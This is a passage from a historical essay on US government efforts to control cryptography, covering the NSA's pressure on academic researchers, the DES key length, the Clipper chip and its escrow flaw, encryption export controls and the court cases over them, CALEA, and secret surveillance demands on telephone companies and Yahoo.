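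By 1980 the agency was more watchful. In 1978 the NSF's director had suggested that the NSA fund some unclassified research itself, and Inman liked the idea. In the summer of 1980 he wrote to the foundation that publishing the likely results of new proposals by Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security, and offered to discuss funding them. On 14 August an NSF official told Adleman by phone that the foundation would not fund parts of his project because of an "interagency matter". Inman phoned Adleman the next day to offer NSA funding.

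Adleman turned it down. He feared that the agency would classify his results and cut off his funds if he objected, and that he would have no way to appeal. After *Science* and the *New York Times* reported the dispute, the foundation funded him in December. The grant required him to report sensitive results and included the sixty-day delay described earlier. If officials classified anything, Adleman also had to help them secure his notes. The foundation said it expected this only "in very rare instances".

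MIT refused the same terms for Rivest. The university said the terms conflicted with its policy and were unnecessary, since it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Wallerstein reports that the university and the foundation agreed on "mutually satisfactory" wording, but does not quote it. Rivest received his grant in September 1981. MIT could bargain because it had its own policy and was prepared to delay the grant to defend it.

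Research funding gave the government more leverage over academic cryptographers than it used. Boak told his NSA audience that the government paid for the overwhelming share of serious academic work on cryptography, and called this a "wedge" that nobody had yet used with much force. The officials who awarded the grants had mostly come from universities and shared the researchers' views on academic freedom. Inman had more success with the military, which promised him that the Office of Naval Research would coordinate its grants with the NSA. Agencies often don't have to explain why they reject a proposal, so nobody can say how much research that promise prevented.

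### Inman looks for a compromise

An internal panel gave Inman three choices: do nothing, seek a new law, or try for voluntary cooperation. He tried the law first. In a speech in January 1979, he proposed limits that the Atomic Energy Act lacked. He said that any restriction should cover only a small core of critical information, that the government should have to justify it before a judge, and that anyone who lost money should receive prompt compensation. But his bill was "dead on arrival", according to the agency's internal history. Congress wanted to remove Pentagon restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's control over anything that touched academic freedom. Boak also thought that the public did not see ciphers as a danger comparable to the bomb.

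The government was itself divided, so academics who resisted the NSA were not resisting all of it. A presidential directive of November 1977 had given the Commerce Department responsibility for protecting communications unrelated to national security, and the department wanted American companies to sell encryption. *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* (Walling, Parker and Wood, 1981), a study for the department, recommended that officials stop using arms export rules against scientific talks and papers, and that they impose secrecy orders only where the government had shown that the danger outweighed the social and economic benefits.

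That left voluntary cooperation. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, used NSF money to set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which first met in March 1980. Baum, who had been chancellor of Davida's university, chaired it. Its nine members included Davida, the NSA's general counsel, and representatives of the main societies for mathematics and computing.

The NSA's lawyer asked the members to assume that open research could endanger the country, because he could not show them the evidence. They accepted this as a working hypothesis and voted seven to one to consider a system of prior restraint. One observer, the mathematician Cipher Deavours, complained that few members knew any cryptology, and compared them to biologists assessing research in physics. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because members without clearances could not judge how much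 secrecy the country needed. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily if they had a choice.

### How voluntary review worked

The group proposed a trial with the following steps:

1. The NSA would consult the technical societies and announce which subjects it wanted to see.
2. An author would send a manuscript to the agency and to a journal at the same time, so that the security review would not hold up publication.
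3. The agency would return the paper promptly and explain any cuts, changes or delays it wanted "to the extent feasible".
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
5. Authors and journals could ignore the outcome, or decline to take part at all.

An earlier draft was only "largely" voluntary, because the committee would also have advised the NSA on whether the government should try to stop publication. The final version was entirely voluntary. It depended on authors to submit their papers, whereas Gregory Breit's committee of 1940 had worked through journal editors.

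Davida was the only member to vote against it. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He told the House committee that a programmer with a cheap microprocessor could turn an abstract procedure into a working cipher machine almost overnight. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

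By 1982 the agency had reviewed about 46 papers. It found a national security problem in two, and resolved both to everyone's satisfaction. This is a good record for a small field, but we can learn little from it about the hardest case, a major discovery whose author refuses to change a word. The NSA worried about that case too. It disliked simultaneous submission because a journal might accept a dangerous paper before the agency had finished reading it, and it was also uneasy about the precedent.

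Wallerstein, writing for the National Academies in 1982, thought the scheme suited cryptography for reasons that would not hold elsewhere. Only a few dozen people worked in the field, most of them knew each other, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA used cryptography itself and had the skill to judge a paper quickly. Few papers caused it any trouble. In other sciences, officials would find it much harder to tell how a single paper might affect national security.

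Inman recalled that the review lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" because the uses for cryptography grew so rapidly. Davida had feared that the review would become compulsory, but it never did.

### The 56-bit key

The agency had more success with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher that the National Bureau of Standards adopted in January 1977 to protect unclassified government data. Banks and other businesses used it too. The bureau had invited designs from companies, chosen one from IBM and asked the NSA to help test it.

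A key of *n* bits is a string of *n* zeros and ones, so there are 2ⁿ possible keys. Someone who finds no flaw in a cipher can still try every key, which is called exhaustive search. According to the internal history, the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys, so the cut to 56 bits made exhaustive search 256 (2⁸) times easier. A cut to 48 bits would have made it 65,536 (2¹⁶) times easier.

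At a workshop in 1976, experts disagreed about how safe this left the standard. Bureau officials said that a search would take 17,000 years on their existing machines. One scientist replied that by 1990 somebody could build a $72 million machine to do it in a day. The other rows of the table scale these two estimates to the longer and shorter keys:

| Key length | Possible keys | Bureau's machines | Proposed $72 million machine |
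|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 4.4 million years | 256 days |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 17,000 years | 1 day |
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 66 years | Under 6 minutes |

Only a large government was likely to pay for such a machine. Inman later acknowledged that the agency wanted encryption that would protect people and companies from competitors, but not from a country with a dedicated codebreaking effort.

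In 1979, however, Inman had called the allegation that the NSA weakened the standard "totally false". He relied on the Senate committee, which had found that the agency "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" but did not tamper with the design. The committee also reported that most of the scientists it consulted thought the cipher safe for at least five to ten years. Corrigan-Gibbs calls Inman's denial misleading, if not incorrect, which is fair about the key size. The suspicion of a hidden flaw looks weaker, because Boak told his colleagues in 1981 that the agency still knew no way to break the cipher except by trying every key, and that its director had approved it for some classified messages.

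Diffie and Hellman campaigned publicly for a stronger standard and failed. They could publish their criticisms, but the bureau controlled the standard, and manufacturers were reluctant to sell anything else because customers needed machines that worked together. The First Amendment did not help, because shortening the key did not require silencing any researcher. Outside criticism was also harder because IBM withheld some of its design criteria, saying that the NSA had asked it to.

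### Second thoughts

Open research did less damage than Inman had feared. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that the researchers' ideas caught on much more slowly than he had expected, so less foreign traffic was encrypted than the NSA had projected. Good systems became available, but hardly anyone outside governments wanted them. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he said. Hellman added that people who did use strong encryption often made mistakes that let an intelligence agency read their messages. Bomgardner, an agency historian, concludes that "the cryptologic world did not end" and that the NSA carried on successfully, often with academics' help. He has reason to present it that way, but his conclusion also counts against the warnings the agency gave at the time.

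Inman came to share Hellman's worry about weak civilian security. After thieves stole parts of the F-35 fighter's design, he said that if he faced the same choice again, he would ask how quickly researchers could get good encryption into use.

Hellman, who later became Inman's friend, was less comfortable with his own part. He recalled that during the dispute he had stopped asking what was right and had told himself, "Go with this, you've got a tiger by the tail." He recognised the mistake while watching a documentary in which Manhattan Project scientists explained why they had kept working after Germany's defeat. He thought they had decided what they wanted to do and then found reasons for it, and that he had done the same. On reflection he would still have done most of what he did, but he said it "could have been something as bad as inventing nuclear weapons".

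## The Clipper chip and the export controls on encryption, 1991–2000

The demand for encryption that Admiral Inman had missed in the 1970s arrived around 1990, when businesses were linking their personal computers in networks that needed protection. The NSA, which had once argued with a few dozen academics about research papers, was now arguing about products with opponents that included the largest American computer companies. The government offered the public a strong cipher to which officials would hold the keys, and used export licences to discourage companies from selling strong ciphers to which officials had no keys. By January 2000 it had given up its plan to hold the keys and most of the export restrictions.

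### The case for wiretaps

A wiretap may be the only way to prove a conspiracy whose members will not talk to the police, because it records them discussing the crime. If ordinary telephones scrambled every call with an unbreakable cipher, a judge could still authorise a wiretap, but the police would hear only noise. Intelligence agencies similarly worried about losing access to foreign communications. In one of the export cases, a State Department official told the court that encryption could conceal the communications of foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers.

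Few people on either side denied that the public needed encryption. In 1994, a panel that included NSA and Justice Department officials and the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie examined the dispute. Its report, *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* (Landau, Kent et al., 1994), describes how Soviet intelligence listened for several years in the 1970s to calls between IBM executives on the company's private microwave network. The panel thought the real disagreement was about how much harm criminals could do if they could hide their calls, and how to weigh that harm against privacy.

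In 1992, AT&T announced a device that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES, the government's 56-bit cipher. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) recounts that the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative that police could decrypt. AT&T agreed to use it in return for the government's promise to buy many of the new devices, at more than $1,000 each, and recalled the DES models.

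The White House announced the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the government was partly trying to prevent a mass market in telephone encryption that would obstruct authorised wiretaps.

### How Clipper worked

The Clipper chip used key escrow, which stores a copy of an encryption key so that the government can obtain it. Denning and Smid's *Key Escrowing Today* describes the aim as strong security for communications combined with authorised access for law enforcement and national security. The NSA supplied a secret cipher called Skipjack, which the manufacturer sealed inside a tamper-resistant chip. Skipjack used 80-bit keys, which gave it about 17 million (2²⁴) times as many possible keys as DES.

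The government let a small group of outside experts examine Skipjack. They estimated that in 36 years, breaking it by trying every key would cost the same as breaking DES did in 1993. This assumes that the price of computing halves every eighteen months, so each of the 24 extra bits in Skipjack's key adds a year and a half.

A call and a wiretap worked like this:

1. Each chip had a serial number and a permanent secret key of its own, called the unit key. Two escrow agents, the Treasury and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, formerly the National Bureau of Standards), each held one part of it. Neither part was enough without the other.
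2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a new 80-bit session key, which encrypted that call only.
3. The sender's chip encrypted a copy of the session key with its unit key. It put the result in a Law Enforcement Access Field of 128 bits: 32 for the serial number, 80 for the encrypted session key and 16 for a checksum, a short number that lets a receiver test whether the field is genuine. The chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all the chips shared.
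4. The receiving chip tested the field and would not decrypt the call unless the field passed.
5. Police with legal authority recorded the call and the field. They used the family key to read the serial number and took it to the two agents, who released their parts of the unit key. With the unit key the police could recover the session key, and with that the call.

### A voluntary standard that few people wanted

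NIST asked for public comments and received 320, of which two were favourable, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history of the dispute from a think tank that favours strong encryption. Diffie objected that public-key cryptography had freed people from having to trust a third party with their keys, and that escrow would make them do so again. Companies disliked having to buy an expensive chip from a single supplier. The government called Clipper voluntary, but many people suspected that it would eventually ban other encryption.

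Civil liberties groups, including the new Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), worked with companies that had commercial reasons to object. A trade association of 26 computer firms criticised the plan, even though one of its members, AT&T, was about to sell the chip. An electronic petition against Clipper gathered more than 50,000 signatures. In February 1994 the government adopted the chip as a voluntary standard for federal agencies, hoping that its own purchases would lead the rest of the market to adopt it. In a poll the next month, 80 per cent of Americans opposed Clipper.

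Clipper could have preserved most wiretaps by becoming the usual choice, because most criminals use whatever telephone the shops sell. This weakens the objection of Senator Patrick Leahy, who doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which the government held the keys. But Clipper could become the usual choice only if millions of law-abiding people bought it.

### Sixteen bits

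Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, investigated what prevented someone from using Skipjack without sending a working access field. The NSA had lent him a prototype computer card containing a version of the chip and had agreed that he could publish his findings. Blaze (1994) pointed out in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that the receiving chip had the call's session key but not the sender's unit key, so it could test only the field's checksum and not whether the field contained a copy of the session key.

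Because the checksum had only 16 bits, a random 128-bit string had one chance in 65,536 of passing as a valid field. A cheat could try random strings on his own chip until it accepted one, without knowing the family key or how the chip computed the checksum. This would take about 65,000 tries on average. He would then send that string with his message. The receiver's unmodified chip would accept the string and decrypt the message normally, but police who opened the field would find a meaningless serial number and no session key.

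Each try took Blaze 38 milliseconds, so the average search took about 42 minutes. That was too long for someone waiting to make a telephone call, but acceptable for stored files and perhaps for e-mail. Sixty cards working together could finish the search in under 45 seconds. If both parties were willing to cheat, there was an easier method. The sender could leave out the access field, and the receiver could generate one on his own chip and feed it back in.

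The obvious repair was a longer checksum. A 32-bit checksum would have made the same search take about five years on one card. But the 128-bit field was full, so the designers would have had to either enlarge it and rework many of the chips and programs, or leave out part of the session key and make police search for the missing part. Making the chip test each field more slowly would have inconvenienced honest users more than a cheat who could leave a computer running.

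Blaze's finding broke the bargain behind the scheme, in which the public received a strong cipher and the police kept their access. He pointed out that someone could write a software patch that removed the access and distribute it over the internet to people with no special skill. He had not found a way to eavesdrop on anyone, and Skipjack was as strong as before.

The *New York Times* put the flaw on its front page in June 1994. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* replied that the method was of little use for telephone calls, and that government researchers had always accepted that a user who took enough trouble could defeat the access field. It also said that anyone trying to avoid the police would probably use a different device or encrypt the message twice. The statement was a reasonable defence of the engineering, but it conceded Leahy's point about determined criminals.

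Some AT&T executives could not understand why an employee would publish a flaw in a system the company was selling. The managers of Bell Laboratories backed him regardless of the effect on sales or relations with the government. He remained free to publish a warning because his employer protected him, much as Stanford had protected Martin Hellman in 1977.

Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's paper Clipper's final death blow. Blaze himself thinks it may have hastened the end, but that escrow would have failed anyway. A growing database of everyone's keys would have been a tempting target for thieves, and Clipper needed special hardware when software could encrypt at almost no cost. Blaze's account is more persuasive because he had every reason to claim the credit and instead played down his paper's role. It also fits the fact that AT&T was the only company that ever made a full product with the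 system.

### What the export limits did at home

Officials next tried to get companies to build escrow into their own software. Starting in 1995, they proposed letting government-certified private firms hold the keys, and offered easier exports in return. Critics called these proposals "Clipper II" and "Clipper III". The offer had value because the export limits were severe.

Any company could make and sell strong encryption inside the United States, but it needed an arms licence to sell the same product abroad because the law still classed encryption as a munition. The State Department, advised by the NSA, generally refused licences for software with keys longer than 40 bits, though it was more lenient with products for banks. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit DES key has 65,536 times as many. The $72 million machine that a scientist had imagined in 1976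 would have taken a day to search every DES key, but only about 1.3 seconds to search every 40-bit key.

The export limits also weakened products sold in the United States. Some large firms wrote and supported two versions of each program, one for export and one for home, but many others could not afford to, so they sold the weak version to Americans as well. The licensing process also showed officials what companies were developing and let them favour ciphers they liked. Companies learned not to complain, and the National Research Council reported that vendors had "considerable incentive" to suppress public criticism of the regulators who controlled their licences.

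Some of the damage from the export rules continued after they were lifted. In March 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, which a computer could by then break in hours. Engineers had left the option in their software long after anyone needed it. A similar attack, called Logjam, followed in May.

### Phil Zimmermann and PGP

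In January 1991, Senator Joe Biden put language into an anti-terrorism bill saying that communications companies should ensure the government could obtain the plain text of messages when the law allowed. The proposal did not become law. The same year, Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and privacy campaigner, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt e-mail and files with public keys.

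People posted PGP only on American sites, but foreigners could download it, and the government treated posting software on the internet as exporting it. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for about three years, during which he risked prosecution under the laws against arms smuggling. Meanwhile, PGP spread around the world, and the government could not recall the copies. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or giving reasons. Because the case never went to court, other programmers still did not know whether they could safely post encryption software online.

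### Three plaintiffs and the question of code

Three other people went to court to find out. Each wanted to publish source code, the text of a program in a language programmers can read. A computer can run it only after another program, a compiler, has translated it.

In March 1994 the State Department told Phil Karn, an engineer, that he could freely export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which had pages of source code in its fifth part. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code. The department classified the diskette as a munition, although anyone abroad who bought the book could type the code in.

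Karn lost in March 1996, when Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what officials put on the munitions list. Richey assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment covered the code. But he found that the government was regulating the diskette for what it could do, not for the ideas it expressed, and that the national security interest was strong enough to justify this. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 after the government changed the rules.

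Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he devised a cipher called Snuffle, partly to make a political point about the export rules. The rules covered ciphers but not one-way hash functions, which condense data in a way that nobody can reverse. He thought this distinction was absurd, because Snuffle turned any such function into a cipher. Bernstein wanted to publish an academic paper, two short programs and a set of instructions in English. The State Department told him he would need a licence for all of them. It exempted the paper in June 1995, four months after he sued.

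A district judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1997 she ruled the same way on the rules that replaced them. The government appealed, and in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges agreed with her. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations". The government had argued that code was different because it could control a machine. Fletcher answered that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this could not give officials the power to license speech.

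If code was speech, the licensing system needed strict safeguards: a short, definite time limit, quick access to a judge, and a requirement that the censor go to court and prove the case for suppression. The export rules had none of these. Officials had ninety days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and rejected applicants could not appeal to a court. However, the ruling covered only source code as cryptographers used it, and did not hold that all software was speech. The government might still have been able to license some code if it had built in the safeguards.

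Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein used code to discuss ideas, but thought exporting encryption code was closer to conduct than to speech, because most people who obtain it never read it and only want to make their messages secret. Nelson argued that Bernstein could challenge how officials had treated him, but could not have the whole system struck down. His objection is serious, and it grows stronger as software becomes longer and fewer of its users read any of it.

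Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. Officials ruled in 1997 that four of his five programs needed an export licence. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing code without one, but would need a licence for the electronic version if it included controlled software. A district judge decided that encryption code was too functional for the First Amendment to protect. A three-judge panel of the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). The panel compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It added that national security could still outweigh the right to publish code if the government showed that the harm was real and that its rules would reduce it.

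### Why the Supreme Court never ruled

The courts had disagreed, and one Ninth Circuit judge suggested that the Supreme Court might take up Bernstein's case. The Supreme Court never had to settle the matter, because the government kept changing the rules being challenged. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Karn and Bernstein then had to fight new regulations. In January 2000 the government relaxed the rules again, and the Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back for a judge to consider the new version.

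Bernstein's victory also stopped being a precedent. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) recounts that the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. After the January 2000 changes, Bernstein asked for the case to go back to the lower court, according to EFF's archive. He also challenged the new rules, and in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003) he reported that a government lawyer had told the court in October 2002 that officials would not enforce several parts of them. The judge dismissed the case in 2003 because Bernstein could no longer show that the rules threatened him.

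The government had ended the *Progressive* case over the hydrogen bomb in a similar way, by dropping it before an appeal court could rule. Each time, the people challenging the restrictions could publish, but they won no decision that would bind a later administration. *Junger* was the only appeal court ruling that still stood, and it did not rule out controls.

### Why the controls fell

Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study encryption policy. Its 1996 report recommended that Americans stay legally free to make, sell and use any encryption within the United States. It also found that people could debate the policy sensibly without secret information. This contradicted officials' long-standing claim that critics would agree with them if they knew the secrets, and it carried weight because most of the committee's members had security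 clearances. The committee wanted the government to relax export controls gradually, starting with 56-bit products, but not to abolish them. It advised officials to try escrow in their own systems before pressing it on anyone else.

The government moved in that direction slowly:

| Date | What companies could export |
|---|---|
| Until late 1996 | Generally 40-bit products, with an arms licence for anything stronger |
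| From the end of 1996 | 56-bit products, if the company submitted a plan to build in key recovery, a later name for escrow |
| September 1998 | 56-bit products without a licence or a recovery plan, and stronger ones for uses such as banking and health records |
| January 2000 | Products with keys of any length for most private customers, and openly published source code |

On 16 September 1999, the White House announced the last step in relaxing export controls on encryption, against the wishes of the Justice Department, the FBI and the intelligence agencies. Restrictions remained on sales to sanctioned countries and foreign governments.

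Critics' best argument against the purpose of the controls was that foreign companies also offered strong encryption. A George Washington University study of June 1999 counted more than 500 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products, in nearly 70 countries, and found the products about as good as American ones. Limiting American exports could not keep strong encryption from a foreign army or a careful terrorist, but it could slow the spread of encryption to everyone else, because most people used mass-market American programs and took whatever protection came with them. This delay was probably the main benefit for the NSA, so the existence of foreign products does not fully explain why the government gave up this benefit.

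Commercial pressure explains more of the government's decision to relax the controls. Companies were beginning to sell goods and services over the internet, and their customers needed to send card numbers safely. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute forecast that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The wide range suggests the estimate was rough, but a bill to relax the controls and forbid compulsory escrow still gained 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority. The bill never became law, but it showed the White House that Congress might act if the administration did not.

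Technical evidence did the most to defeat escrow, the government's preferred alternative. In 1997 a group of leading cryptographers, including Blaze, Diffie and Ronald Rivest, concluded that a system for recovering everyone's keys would be less secure and more expensive than ordinary encryption, and that nobody knew how to build one on the scale police wanted. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the European Commission rejected American proposals for key recovery the same year. In July 1998 EFF built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. By the time the government freed 56-bit products from licensing two months later, they no longer offered much protection against a well-funded attacker.

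The lawsuits probably shaped the details more than the main decision. Retail software companies had not brought them, and a narrow ruling about academics' source code would not have freed their products from the controls. But the January 2000 rules included an exemption for openly published source code, which was what Bernstein and Junger wanted to post. The Ninth Circuit had ruled for Bernstein four months before the September announcement, so officials had good reason to drop the restriction most likely to be struck down in court.

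These arguments were harder to dismiss because such a broad coalition made them. On their own, privacy groups would have looked indifferent to crime and companies would have looked greedy. Kehl and colleagues give much of the credit to this organising, although as advocates they have an interest in saying so. The academics of the 1970s also had public sympathy and good technical arguments, but they did not have the support of an industry with billions of dollars at stake. That seems the most likely reason Diffie and Hellman failed to get a longer key for DES while the campaigners of the 1990s got strong encryption into ordinary products.

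Ten years after the decision of 2000, wiretapping had not collapsed as feared, and the serious harm that officials had predicted was hard to find. In the official figures for 2010, which Blaze cites, American investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never stopped them from obtaining the evidence. Police found other ways to read messages, since an unencrypted copy usually exists on a computer they can search or break into. The figures make his case look slightly stronger than it is, because investigators may not seek a wiretap they expect to be useless, and few people encrypted their calls in 2010.

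The freedom to export has lasted since then. It rests on regulations, however, and a president could tighten them without a vote in Congress.

### The wiretap law that passed

The campaigners lost one important fight. Telephone companies were replacing their equipment with digital systems, which the FBI feared it would be unable to tap. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which Congress passed in 1994, required telephone companies to keep their networks open to lawful wiretaps. The companies were no longer free to decide whether to build a network that nobody could tap.

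Privacy groups did win an exception for encryption. A telephone company does not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and holds the information needed to undo it. The official record of the bill also states that a company may offer encryption without keeping any means of decrypting it. The law therefore required companies to build police access into their networks, but not into the encryption of the messages those networks carried.

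Security experts had warned that hackers might also exploit access built for the police. In 2024 American investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several telephone and internet companies. That November the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and gained access to the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied some of the information that police had requested under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use such material to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

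The two agencies did not say that the hackers had entered through the wiretap systems or used them to listen to calls, so CALEA may not have caused the breach. But the law had required the companies to maintain systems that hold some of the most sensitive information in their networks. In December 2024 the cybersecurity agency advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, which a telephone company cannot decrypt for the police or for anyone who has broken into its network.

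## Secret cooperation by telephone, internet and security companies, 2001–2014

The companies that defeated the export controls had argued their case publicly to customers, newspapers and Congress. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government made many of its demands in secret, and companies usually could not disclose them. Much of this became public through leaks, above all the documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave to journalists in 2013.

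### The telephone companies and Qwest

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some calls and e-mails between the United States and other countries without warrants, and to collect records of Americans' calls in bulk. The programme bypassed the secret court that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) had set up to approve intelligence wiretaps inside the country. The NSA needed the telephone companies because they owned the cables and the billing records. The largest companies helped, and had letters assuring them that the president had authorised the work and that it was lawful.

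The *New York Times* revealed the wiretaps in December 2005. Weeks later, Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, gave the Electronic Frontier Foundation documents about a room in San Francisco where equipment copied internet traffic for the NSA.

In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that Qwest, the main telephone company in fourteen western states, had refused to give its customers' call records to the NSA. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's former chief executive, confirmed this and said Nacchio had refused because the agency offered no warrant or other legal process. But Nacchio was then awaiting trial for insider trading, and a jury convicted him in 2007. Part of his defence was that he had expected secret government contracts to raise Qwest's revenue. In court papers released that October, he claimed that the NSA had made an improper request in February 2001, more than six months before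 the September 11 attacks, and had withheld work from Qwest when he declined.

Prosecutors disputed this, and the trial judge kept most of the classified evidence out, so no court decided whether the agency had retaliated. Nacchio had an obvious motive to claim retaliation. The refusal is better supported than the early date or the alleged retaliation, because the newspaper learned of it from other sources.

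Customers filed dozens of lawsuits against the companies that had cooperated. In July 2006 a federal judge, Vaughn Walker, refused to dismiss the one against AT&T, and the companies faced potentially enormous damages. Congress protected them with the FISA Amendments Act, which Bush signed on 10 July 2008. It required judges to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on a written assurance that the president had authorised the programme and that officials had found it lawful. A judge could check whether substantial evidence supported the certification, but whether the programme had been lawful no longer affected the outcome. Walker dismissed the cases in 2009, and an appeal court upheld the immunity in 2011.

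Supporters of immunity argued that a company should not have to second-guess the president in an emergency, and that firms punished for helping would hesitate next time. That argument is fair for the first weeks after the attacks but much weaker for the fifth year. Immunity also removed the best reason a company's lawyers had to refuse, and it meant that Qwest gained nothing from having been more careful than its competitors.

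### Yahoo in the surveillance court

On the day Bush signed the Act, the acting solicitor general, Garre (2008), wrote to notify the judges hearing a secret appeal by Yahoo. An earlier stopgap law, the Protect America Act of August 2007, had let the attorney general and the director of national intelligence order companies to help gather foreign intelligence about people reasonably believed to be abroad. The orders could last a year, and officials did not need a warrant for each person. Yahoo received its first orders in November 2007 and refused to comply, so the government took it to the surveillance court.

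Yahoo argued on behalf of its American customers that the surveillance violated the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and generally requires a warrant. It said the warrant requirement had no exception for foreign intelligence. Even if it did, the company said, this surveillance was unreasonable because no judge decided beforehand whether there was good reason to suspect a particular target.

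The government answered that Yahoo had no right to argue for its customers' privacy, but both courts disagreed. Yahoo's lawyers wrote in ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014) that this win alone was worth the fight. Customers did not know about the surveillance, so if Yahoo could not challenge an order, hardly anyone could have done so until prosecutors used the results in a criminal trial.

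Yahoo lost on everything else. The surveillance court ruled against it on 25 April 2008, and the court of review agreed on 22 August. *In re Directives to Yahoo* (Selya, 2008) compared the case to drug tests for school athletes, which the Supreme Court had allowed without warrants because they served a purpose beyond ordinary policing. Selya found that foreign intelligence was such a purpose and that waiting for warrants would lose information. He then weighed the intrusion against the safeguards. One safeguard was that before the government targeted an American abroad, the attorney general had to find probable cause that the person was a foreign power or its agent. That rule came from an executive order, not the statute, so a president could have changed it.

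Selya wrote that Yahoo had presented "no evidence of any actual harm". Yahoo had pointed out that some accounts on the government's first list were closed or had never existed, but he dismissed this as speculation. Yahoo could not find better evidence. The government had given the judges a secret appendix, longer than the file both sides shared, which contained its targeting procedures and an earlier ruling on them. Yahoo's lawyers first saw it in August 2014. The judges also accepted an assurance that the government kept no database of information collected incidentally from Americans who weren't targets, and Yahoo could not check it.

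### A fine that doubled every week

The surveillance began before the appeal was over. ZwillGen recounts that Yahoo's lawyers could not read the April ruling until four days after the court issued it, and could not take notes. They received a copy on 5 May and were told to say that day whether Yahoo would comply. They asked for a delay while they appealed. The government responded with its *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2008), which was unsealed in 2014. It sought a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling each week, if the court refused the delay and Yahoo still had not complied a day later.

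A week at the starting rate costs $1.75 million, so the total after *n* weeks is $1.75 million × (2ⁿ − 1):

| Week | Fine per day | Total by the end of the week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250,000 | $1.75 million |
| 2 | $500,000 | $5.25 million |
| 4 | $2 million | $26.25 million |
| 8 | $32 million | $446.25 million |
| 12 | $512 million | $7.17 billion |

Yahoo's revenue in 2008 was about $7.2 billion, according to a *Washington Post* article carried by the NZ Herald. The company could hardly have explained such a loss to its shareholders, since the case was classified. The court refused the delay, and Yahoo began to comply on 12 May without paying anything.

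The Justice Department later said it had sought penalties only after Yahoo disobeyed a court order. That is true, and courts often use fines to enforce their orders. But an appeal is worth less when the surveillance goes ahead while it is pending, because officials will already have read the data by the time a company wins.

Yahoo's defeat also weakened other companies' position. With the court's permission, the government showed them papers from the case to persuade them to hand over data, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine to get Yahoo to turn over users' email information*. They could learn that Yahoo had lost, but Yahoo could not ask them for support. An edited version of the ruling came out in January 2009 without Yahoo's name, which stayed secret until June 2013.

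### Lavabit's keys

Lavabit was a small encrypted e-mail service that Ladar Levison ran from Dallas. On 28 June 2013 the FBI brought him an order concerning one customer. The customer's name was secret, but Reason's *When the Feds Leaned on Secure Email Company Lavabit* (2016) reports that officials later forgot to black out the e-mail address, which was Snowden's. The order covered metadata, such as whom the customer wrote to and when he logged in, but not the contents of his messages.

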